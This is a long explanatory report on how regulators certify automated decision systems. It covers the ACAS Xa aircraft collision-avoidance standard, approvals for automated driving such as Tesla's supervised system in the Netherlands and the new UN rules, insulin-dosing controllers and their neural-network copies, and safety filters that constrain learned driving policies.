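The standard has two volumes and supplementary material. The first volume sets performance requirements, and the second describes the algorithms that track other aircraft and choose advisories. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) explains that manufacturers may choose the programming language and hardware, as long as the system produces the intended output. The standard also supplies the logic table, so manufacturers do not compute their own.

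Suppose the costs in one test situation are 0.012 for a descent and 0.013 for no advisory, as in the head-on encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated. A unit that follows the standard advises a descent, because it has the lower cost. If a manufacturer's unit gives no advisory, the manufacturer has a fault to correct, even if its engineers think that giving none would be wiser. The engineers don't have to defend the penalty for an alert or the assumed pilot delay, because the committee set both for all manufacturers.

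The standards committee and the authorities evaluated the table's advice once, so each manufacturer has to show only that its unit gives the same advice. This is much like checking any other avionics software, which helps explain how a table that nobody can read could be approved under existing procedures.

The standard leaves some room for other designs. According to its summary on GlobalSpec, a site that sells technical standards, every unit must meet the requirements for working with other aircraft's systems. Authorities may waive other requirements that come from one particular way of building the system if the manufacturer provides evidence of equivalent performance. In principle, a manufacturer could use this provision to propose a neural network that imitates the table, but it would have to argue that the differences do not matter. The VerticalCAS networks agreed with their table 94.9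 percent of the time, so the manufacturer of a similar network would have to justify differences in about one situation in twenty.

### What counts as a failure

Certification engineers classify each way that equipment can fail by how bad the effect would be, from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. EASA's *Certification Specifications for European Technical Standard Orders (CS-ETSO)* (2025), which added an equipment standard for ACAS Xa in September 2025, gives these classes:

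| Failure | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect advisory | The pilot needs an advisory and gets the wrong one | Hazardous |
| Missing advisory | The pilot needs an advisory and gets none | Hazardous |
| False advisory | The pilot gets an advisory without needing one | Major |
| Announced loss | The system stops working and the crew is told | Minor |

The first three rows apply when the crew has no warning that the equipment is faulty. The FAA uses the same classes for them.

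This ranking resembles the penalties in the ACAS X model, which penalizes a near mid-air collision far more heavily than an unnecessary alert. But the classes determine how carefully a manufacturer must develop the equipment. Maggard explains that software whose failure could cause an unannounced missing or incorrect advisory must meet Level B of DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software. Level B, the second strictest of five levels, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to test both outcomes of every decision in the code.

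The FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than it normally would for a hazardous failure, because pilots also look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart. It does not allow manufacturers to use those protections to justify a less severe classification. Maggard reports that some applicants still wrongly classify an unannounced loss of TCAS II as minor, or as having no effect on safety.

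A collision over Brazil in 2006 shows why the FAA objects. The crew of an Embraer business jet did not notice that their transponder and TCAS were not working. The jet collided with a Boeing 737 without either crew receiving a warning, and everyone aboard the Boeing died. The accident helped persuade the engineers responsible for TCAS to reconsider how crews learn of a failure and how seriously to classify one.

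These classes all concern equipment malfunctions. Jeannin and colleagues found situations where a prototype table gave no advisory even though an immediate descent would have prevented a near mid-air collision. If the final table has similar gaps, a unit that reproduces them is working as designed. Level B software checks would not reveal the gaps, because they compare the unit with the standard.

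### The evidence for the table

Most of the evidence for the table comes from simulation. Analysts estimated the 20 percent reduction in near mid-air collisions using the same kind of safety simulation as in earlier studies of TCAS II 7.1. The NTSB cites another result from the FAA's studies, a 65 percent fall in the overall alert rate. EUROCONTROL's replay of recorded European encounters supports a reduction of about that size, with 61 percent fewer resolution advisories.

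Katz and colleagues describe 279 scripted encounters and nine months of ordinary flying, which tested tracking and the timing of warnings but not collision risk. EUROCONTROL's validation came closest to an independent review because a different organisation tested the logic on traffic from another continent, although the encounter model it used was partly American in design.

Authorities compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II, which was already in service and had known weaknesses, and concluded that ACAS Xa was at least an acceptable substitute. They did not ask for proof that its table is safe in every situation. This is a sensible test for a replacement, because rejecting a somewhat better system would leave the older one in place, but it is a weaker basis for judging a system that has no predecessor.

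This evidence does not depend on how engineers produced the policy, so they could test a neural network in the same simulations and flight encounters. The next stage is harder to complete with a network, because the manufacturer has to trace each part of the software to a requirement. Each entry in the logic table must equal the number in the standard, but no such requirement exists for a single weight in a trained network.

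### Has any airliner flown with it?

In May 2026, Bianco, a former FAA air traffic manager, argued in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the public debate about artificial intelligence in air traffic control had come too late. Bianco wrote that commercial aircraft had used an AI-based collision avoidance system for years, and that it was replacing TCAS II as airlines renewed their equipment.

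The official record contradicts this. According to Maggard, the FAA had neither granted an approval under TSO-C219 nor received an application for one by September 2023. In its January 2026 report on the Washington collision, the NTSB stated that no operational ACAS Xa systems had been deployed. Any system an airline installed after that report would have been in use for a few months at most when Bianco's article appeared.

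The mistake may come from confusing approval of a standard with approval of a product. The FAA accepted ACAS Xa in 2020 in the sense that it published the requirements a manufacturer would have to meet.

Bianco also writes that the versions aboard aircraft use deep neural networks to compress the table. If no units were in service, neither were any such networks. The published standard describes algorithms that use the table, and the networks that Julian, Katz and others verified were research prototypes. Bianco seems to have combined the airliner standard with this research, much of which concerns ACAS Xu.

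In a table in its report, the NTSB adds to the confusion by describing the logic of ACAS X as using "machine learning-based algorithms". Data influenced the design, but the advice comes from a written model and written costs. The difference matters because an official who believed that regulators had already approved a learned system for this task might see less reason for caution about the next one.

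Bianco makes a stronger case about why authorities could accept ACAS X. The system acts only as a last resort, for the length of one encounter, and a pilot carries out its advice. It was also tested for years. A learned system could meet those conditions too, although meeting them would not show that its advice was good.

### Why airlines have waited

The NTSB gives European law as the first reason for the delay in adopting ACAS Xa. Boeing and Airbus would not modify their aircraft to carry a system they could not certify for European airspace. That obstacle disappeared in March 2025, but airlines are not required to switch. The FAA has accepted no applications for new TCAS II designs since March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing designs indefinitely and would have to move to ACAS Xa only if they could no longer obtain parts.

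An airline that switched to ACAS Xa voluntarily would pay for new equipment and training. It would get fewer alerts and a modest reduction in a collision risk that TCAS II has already made very small. Some operators cannot switch. The NTSB found that no ACAS Xa hardware was available for the family of regional jets involved in the Washington collision.

TCAS spread because the law required it. The NTSB had called for collision avoidance systems since the late 1960s, but the FAA did not make TCAS mandatory on large airliners until 1989, three years after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

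### Recommendations after the Washington collision

The NTSB now wants a similar requirement for ACAS X. In a letter dated 17 February, NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations, several of which concern the new system:

- New aircraft that must carry TCAS should have the appropriate version of ACAS X instead, and airlines should retrofit existing aircraft.
- The FAA should study whether ACAS Xa could issue traffic alerts and resolution advisories at lower altitudes. If it safely could, the FAA should require the change on all aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system.
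- Helicopters should carry ACAS Xr in the airspace around the busiest US airports, once there is a published standard for it.
- Traffic alerts should tell the crew where the other aircraft is, instead of only announcing "Traffic, traffic", and displays should show which way it is heading.

The recommendation about altitude may matter most, since the simulations of the collision showed little benefit from ACAS Xa at the present altitude limits. The NTSB explains that the limits for TCAS were set when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of those alerts can now be prevented, but nobody lowered the limits. This is a reason to study the limits again, but it doesn't establish that they should be lowered, because alerts about nearby aircraft in the air could still disrupt landings.

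The helicopter recommendation depends on ACAS Xr. In January 2026 the standard for that system was still a draft, and its developers had not decided the altitude below which it would stop giving advice.

*NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. One concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can show them to the crew. The FAA had not said whether it would require this equipment. Ryan does not report how the FAA answered the recommendations on ACAS X.

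Congress has also focused on ADS-B In. The House passed the ALERT Act, and the Senate has a competing bill, the ROTOR Act. On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the two chambers' transport committees announced an agreement in principle on the civil aviation provisions. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must broadcast their position would also have to carry ADS-B In. Negotiators had not agreed on rules for military aircraft, and the agreement was not yet law. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee, said he was confident that Congress would pass the legislation before its term ended.

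ADS-B In is not a substitute for ACAS X. It can warn a crew about traffic, but it does not tell them to climb or descend, and it does not coordinate their manoeuvre with the other aircraft. ACAS X uses the same broadcasts as one of its sources and checks them by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. If every airliner had to carry an ADS-B receiver, moving to ACAS Xa might become cheaper, depending on how manufacturers built the equipment. The announced agreement, as Walsh describes it, does not include the move to ACAS Xa.

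### What the rules allow for machine learning

Aviation authorities have begun to write separate guidance for learned systems. The methods behind DO-178C depend on engineers stating what each piece of software should do and then checking that it does so. Much of what a trained network should do is implicit in its training data.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications by how much authority people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person in a team, and Level 3 systems act much more independently. The guidance covers the first two levels. It also assumes that the developer trains the model beforehand and that the model does not keep learning in service, the same condition Kochenderfer and colleagues recommended in 2010.

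EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing every weight to a requirement. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the training and test data represent them. The developer then tests the trained model on data kept out of training and checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one that passed. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this approach.

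The 2024 guidance covers supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without such answers. It leaves reinforcement learning for later. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Its first edition covers only models trained by supervised learning before the system enters service.

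The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so a manufacturer cannot get approval merely by following it.

EASA's 2024 guidance would cover only one of the two networks described earlier. Julian and Kochenderfer used supervised learning, training their network to reproduce a table that supplies a right answer for every training example, and the network stays fixed afterwards. Cone and colleagues trained theirs by trial and error, so the guidance would not cover it even if it performed better. The developers of the first network would still have to deal with the situations in which it disagrees with the table, and some researchers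 have proposed a separate safety net for those situations.

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have certified a learned system for a task, such as issuing resolution advisories, in which a wrong output would be hazardous. A company that applied to certify one could cite ACAS Xa as a precedent for accepting a policy that no person wrote line by line, but not for accepting a policy learned from data.

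## What have road and medical regulators accepted?

Learned systems have gained more acceptance on the road than in aviation. Neural networks already steer cars on public roads in the United States and parts of Europe. Road safety rules cover how a car performs, how its manufacturer manages safety and what happens once the car is in use, so regulators have not had to learn to inspect networks. The main rules are the same whether engineers trained the policy or computed it.

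### American carmakers certify themselves

In the United States, a carmaker declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without government approval. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none yet sets requirements for automated driving. States may require their own permits.

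On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, after certifying for itself that they met federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply to a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A driverless car that kept its steering wheel and mirrors would raise few of these questions, even if it drove badly.

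NHTSA deals with bad driving after it happens, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In October 2025, it began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, the company's supervised driving system, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. There were 58 such reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Sina. If NHTSA finds an unreasonable safety risk, it can seek a recall.

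A recall of driving software usually means an update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 taxis after some had driven past stopped school buses. Legally, such a recall depends on whether the car behaves dangerously. It does not matter whether the cause is a wrong number in a cost function or something a network learned from recordings, although the manufacturer has to find the cause to correct it.

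A regulator can start a review with little evidence. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence and reports no crashes.

The weakness of this approach is that the public is exposed to a fault before the regulator learns of it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified the three crashes in federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. NHTSA wants to keep collecting crash reports for another three years, with simpler requirements to reduce the burden on companies.

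Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government is also working on rules for how automated cars behave. According to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA expects to identify driving skills that a system must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. The first step is only a request for comments on how to assess performance.

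### How Tesla's supervised system reached Europe

European Union countries approve vehicles before sale. The main standard for driver assistance is UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver stays responsible and keeps watching the road. The manufacturer submits documents describing the system and its safety analysis, and the authority tests the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer then reports on cars in service.

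Tesla's system does more than this regulation allows, so Tesla also used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Article 39 permits exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the ordinary rules require. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's submission covered more than 400 requirements and that the test programme included over 4,500 track scenarios and 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads.

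RDW used its own tests as well as Tesla's evidence. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of RDW testing on tracks and public roads, with over 1,000 test runs. RDW also compared data from test cars using FSD in Europe with data from recent European Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The assessment took more than 18 months and was a substantial examination of how the car behaves, but RDW's account does not mention any inspection of what the network had learned.

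The assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have four or five police-reported crashes over that distance. A system that halved the crash rate would have about two, and chance could easily account for the difference. This much driving can reveal common mistakes but is too little to show how often the system would cause a serious crash.

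RDW's judgement also depends heavily on the driver. In April, RDW wrote that the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June that it was "at least as safe". Both times it gave the reason that sensors continuously check whether the driver is paying attention. RDW therefore approved the network together with an attentive driver, which is weak evidence about how the network would drive alone.

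RDW reports that by June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". It does not define "relevant", so its statement cannot be compared with crash figures for human drivers. At the rate the IIHS study found on American city streets, human drivers would have had about 60 police-reported crashes over that distance.

The approval has been controversial in the Netherlands. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers consider misleading. The infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. In a June statement, issued after the minister answered questions in parliament, RDW stressed its own tests and said it cannot always publish details because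 manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check which evidence most influenced the decision.

In November, RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the system may now exceed speed limits by at most 10 percent. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers its maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. A cap like this is a written rule that anyone can understand and test, even though the driving policy it limits is learned.

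Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Approval for the whole EU requires a vote by member states, which may take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). The Council (ETSC) is a road safety organisation that has opposed systems that start manoeuvres themselves and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. In a letter to the authority, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the planned extension of Regulation 171.

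### Rules for cars with nobody watching the road

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two matching sets of rules for cars that drive without supervision. One is a global technical regulation, which suits countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles in advance.

Neither regulation is binding on manufacturers yet. Governments have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, according to the treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to stop it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. Countries that use the global regulation must first decide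 how much of it to put into national law.

Both texts require the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from development through daily operation. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. After launch, it must monitor the cars and report safety problems, and each car must record data that investigators can retrieve.

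A safety case is a document that combines this evidence with the claims it supports and the arguments connecting the two. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car gives way to pedestrians at crossings. The evidence could include simulations, track tests with dummies and records of test drives, and the argument would explain why these represent the crossings in the city where the car will operate.

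Overall, the car must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical thresholds and required no particular technology. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

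One reason to avoid a single pass mark is the distance it would take to test one. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the true rate per mile is p, the probability of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−pn). Setting this to 0.05 gives:

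n ≈ 3 / p = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

No manufacturer can drive that far before approval, and it might have to start again after a major software update. A safety case lets the manufacturer combine several kinds of weaker evidence, but someone has to judge whether the combination is good enough.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, supported adopting the global regulation but objected to the comparison with a human driver because nobody has defined how to measure it. This difficulty is real, since Waymo's crash studies compare its taxis with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and a competent and careful driver would crash less often than that average. The Alliance prefers to rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk", which is also not defined by a number.

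The Alliance also objected to a requirement that the car's driving must not cause collisions, since no driver can guarantee that. It opposed any review of the safety case before cars go on sale, arguing that NHTSA lacks the legal authority and technical staff for such reviews and that no country can currently carry them out in the depth the draft calls for. If that is right, an authority assessing a large neural network may in practice check only whether the safety case is complete, not whether its conclusion is correct. In September, UN experts were still revising guidance on how to interpret the rules.

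Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. The government must write safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To get authorisation, a company must show that its car can drive itself safely and legally, and the company is then responsible for how the car drives. Inspectors will investigate incidents. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

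| Route | Evidence before use | Checks during use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer's own certification, with no federal test of automated driving | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | In force; driving tests planned |
| UN Regulation 171 with EU exemption (Tesla) | Documents, track and road tests by the authority | Monthly reports to RDW | Valid in the Netherlands, recognised in Finland; EU vote pending |
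| UN Regulation 185 | Audit of safety management, safety case, tests | Monitoring, reports, data recorder | Adopted by the UN forum, not yet in force |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Authorisation against the standard of a careful and competent driver | Investigations, penalties for the company | Full scheme planned for 2027 |

None of these routes has a separate test for learned policies. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving at the university, calls the new UN rules technology neutral. A company with a computed planner could include its model and cost function in the safety case, which might make the case easier to follow. A company with a trained network has to rely more on tests, but the rules don't require it to explain the network's weights.

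### Computing a dose of insulin

The comparison is closer in medicine, where researchers have tested a computed policy and its neural-network copy on the same people. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over years, while too much can make a person lose consciousness the same day. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a controller, which adjusts the dose every few minutes.

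Many of these controllers use model predictive control. They contain equations for how glucose responds to food and insulin, including insulin the pump has already delivered, which keeps acting for hours. They use these equations to forecast glucose under different doses and pick the doses that minimize an objective function.

In a simplified example, the model predicts that glucose will reach 220 milligrams per decilitre in a few hours, the target is 120, and each extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The cost of giving u extra units is:

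(220 − 40u − 120)² + 400u²

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises large doses. The total is lowest at u = 2, which brings the forecast down to 140. Without the second term, the controller would give 2.5 units, bringing the forecast to exactly 120. The designer accepts slightly high glucose to reduce the danger if the forecast is wrong, because nobody can take insulin out of the body.

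A real controller plans a series of small doses, delivers only the first, then takes a new sensor reading and recalculates. Unlike ACAS X, it optimises as it runs and needs no stored table. Its model also often gives a single forecast instead of probabilities, so it is similar to the explicit-model systems described so far but not identical.

### Virtual patients in place of animals

Developers once had to test a new insulin controller on animals before testing it on people. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues describe the simulator in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose characteristics cover the range found among real people with type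 1 diabetes. It also simulates glucose sensor errors and insulin delivery by pumps.

The argument for the simulator was that a few animals cannot represent the differences between patients. A controller that works well for an adult may give a small child too much insulin, and a developer can use the simulator to discover this in minutes without harming anyone.

The simulator is an explicit model, so a controller's good results may depend on the simulator's assumptions. Kovatchev and colleagues presented simulation as a way to rule out bad controllers before a clinical trial, not as proof that a controller would work in people. The FDA accepted the simulator only for this early stage, so human trials still had to follow. The simulator can test a neural network as easily as a written controller, because it uses only the doses they output.

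### The controller and its neural copy

Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested such a network in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, training it to reproduce the doses of a model predictive controller developed at the University of Virginia. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes then spent two consecutive 20-hour sessions in a hotel, using the network in one and the original controller in the other, in random order. Each person served as their own comparison, which matters because people differ greatly in how they respond to insulin.

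| Measure | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time with glucose in the target range | 86% | 87% |
| Time with glucose below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Variability of glucose (coefficient of variation) | 29.3% | 29.1% |

Given identical inputs, the two controllers recommended doses that differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour, or around 3 percent for an adult who needs about one unit per hour between meals. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which would make it easier to run on a small pump. Neither controller caused a serious adverse event.

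This is good evidence that the copy behaves like the original in ordinary use, and it comes from living patients, whereas the AI Clinician's developers evaluated their policy on old hospital records. But fifteen people used the network for 20 hours each, and a total of 300 hours, less than two weeks, is too short to provide evidence about rare failures. A search like the one that found unsafe advice in the VerticalCAS networks could test whether any combination of readings and recent doses makes the insulin network give far more insulin than the controller would.

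The study was a pilot and did not lead directly to a product. The clearances that followed in 2024 and early 2025 went to written controllers. In May 2024, the FDA cleared CamAPS FX, an app from Cambridge that uses model predictive control. It then extended the clearances of two existing systems, Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ, to adults with type 2 diabetes.

The FDA had already accepted neural networks for other medical decisions. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. That year, Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of 900 patients in which the system detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The FDA judged whether those rates were good enough for the intended use. A missed case of eye disease can be caught at a later examination,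 but an insulin controller acts at once, without anyone reviewing its decision.

### Approving a change before it happens

Developers often want to retrain a network after approval, for example to suit a new glucose sensor. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new application. A US law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The law covers medical devices in general, and in December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance for those that use AI.

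A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second is a protocol that specifies the data for retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how the manufacturer will release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how several changes might interact.

Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain an insulin network for a new sensor. The protocol might require that, in a fixed set of tests, time in the target range fall by no more than one percentage point and time with low glucose not rise at all. A version that gains three points in the target range but slightly increases time with low glucose fails, and the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The limits must be set before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer can't choose whichever measure happened to improve. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to give the device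 a new purpose.

Draft UN guidance on AI in vehicles from 2023, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, was more conventional. It recommended that AI software updates should not significantly change certified functions without recertification. RDW followed the same principle when it assessed Tesla's November changes before approving them.

### What exactly is approved?

The differences between these fields are easiest to see when a retrained network chooses differently in one situation out of a hundred.

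Aviation authorities approved a fixed algorithm for ACAS Xa, so the manufacturer would have to justify every difference from it. Using a fixed algorithm keeps units consistent, but it also preserves any mistake in the algorithm's table.

The FDA approves a device mainly on its measured performance for a stated use, though it also looks at how the manufacturer develops its software. It would accept the retrained network if the network passed the agreed tests, whether or not anyone could explain the changed decisions. The tests protect patients only from the errors they catch, and a trial of ordinary size will miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 days of use.

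Under the new UN rules, much of the approval concerns the manufacturer's process. The company must have a safety management system that detects harmful changes, auditors check that the system works, and monitoring is supposed to reveal any problems that the system and the auditors missed. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but a company can follow a sound process and still misjudge a risk. RDW's approval of Tesla's system was closer to the medical approach, since the authority tested the car itself and compared its performance with that of other cars. In the United States, the company could install the new version without prior approval, and NHTSA would act only if the cars then drove dangerously.

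A learned policy can pass a performance test or be developed under an audited process without anyone reading its weights. If a standard specifies the algorithm, a learned policy can comply only by reproducing that algorithm. An aviation authority would have to change what it approves to certify a policy that improves on the ACAS X table by choosing different actions. EASA's proposed "learning assurance" is a step in that direction.

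## Can an explicit model keep a learned system safe?

Tesla and Waymo both combine the two methods. A learned policy proposes an action, and a separate component, called a safety filter, checks the action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Waymo's validation layer checks every path its network proposes, and a written speed cap limits Tesla's driving network in the Netherlands.

In principle, the network handles everything nobody could write down, such as delivery vans and hand signals, while the filter needs only a model of how to avoid disaster. If that model is right, the system stays safe whatever the network proposes, and an authority could examine the filter without understanding the network.

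### One filter, step by step

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) divides a safety filter into three parts. The fallback is a manoeuvre that keeps the system safe, such as braking to a stop. The monitor measures how much margin the fallback would still have after the proposed action. The intervention rule changes the action if that margin would be too small.

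Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it has 20 metres to spare. For any distance d, speed v and braking rate b, this margin is:

h(x) = d − v² / 2b

Here x stands for the state of the car, meaning its distance and speed. The margin is zero or more as long as the car can still stop in time. Engineers call such a function a control barrier function, and the filter allows an action only if:

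dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

The left side is how fast the margin would change under the proposed action, and α is a number the designer chooses. The condition allows a large margin to shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. If the car always satisfies this condition, its margin after t seconds is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

For this car, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

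a ≤ b · (α · h / v − 1)

With α = 1, the limit is 8 × (20 / 20 − 1) = 0, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. If the network proposes to accelerate, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed action, which is to hold speed. At the same speed with a margin of 10 metres, the car would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared. With no margin, it would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is full braking. As long as the margin is not negative, full braking satisfies the condition, so the filter always has an action it can allow.

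A lower α makes the filter interfere with the network sooner and more often. In the starting position, α = 0.5 would require braking at 4 metres per second squared, while α = 2 would permit more acceleration than most cars can produce. Both values prevent the collision if the model is right.

### How much distance should a car keep?

The obstacle in this example never moves. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, covers moving traffic. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time before braking more gently:

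d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking the rear car can reliably achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. For two cars at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8, the minimum distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

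For a stationary obstacle and an instant response, the formula reduces to v² / 2b, the stopping distance in the barrier example. But the barrier condition restricts the car more and more as the margin shrinks, whereas RSS does not restrict it until the distance is too short and then requires it to brake.

RSS's rules also cover cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. They are meant to ensure that a car following them never causes a collision, but another driver can still hit that car.

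The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the distance falls from 56.5 to about 36 metres. A company that chooses the longer distance is better protected if its cars brake poorly, but other drivers will move into the gap and force its cars to drop back again. Neither distance is enough if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

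### When the road is wet

A filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. Suppose the road in the first example is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 5 metres per second squared, but the filter still uses 8. When the car is 25 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the filter calculates a margin of zero and applies full braking. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

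Borquez and Fisac tested this kind of error with simulated model racing cars. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on three harder tracks with sharp corners and right turns. As a fallback, the filter braked the car to a stop while steering straight, fully left or fully right, whichever gave the most clearance. This filter replaces α with a limit on how much of the margin the car may use up in one time step.

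Borquez and Fisac compared a strict filter, with a limit of 8 percent per step, and a permissive one, with a limit of 55 percent. A third filter moved between these limits according to how familiar the policy's inputs were. They measured familiarity with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error made the third filter stricter.

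Each version drove 60 laps with the grip the filter had been built for, and 60 with much less grip, which the filter did not know about:

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
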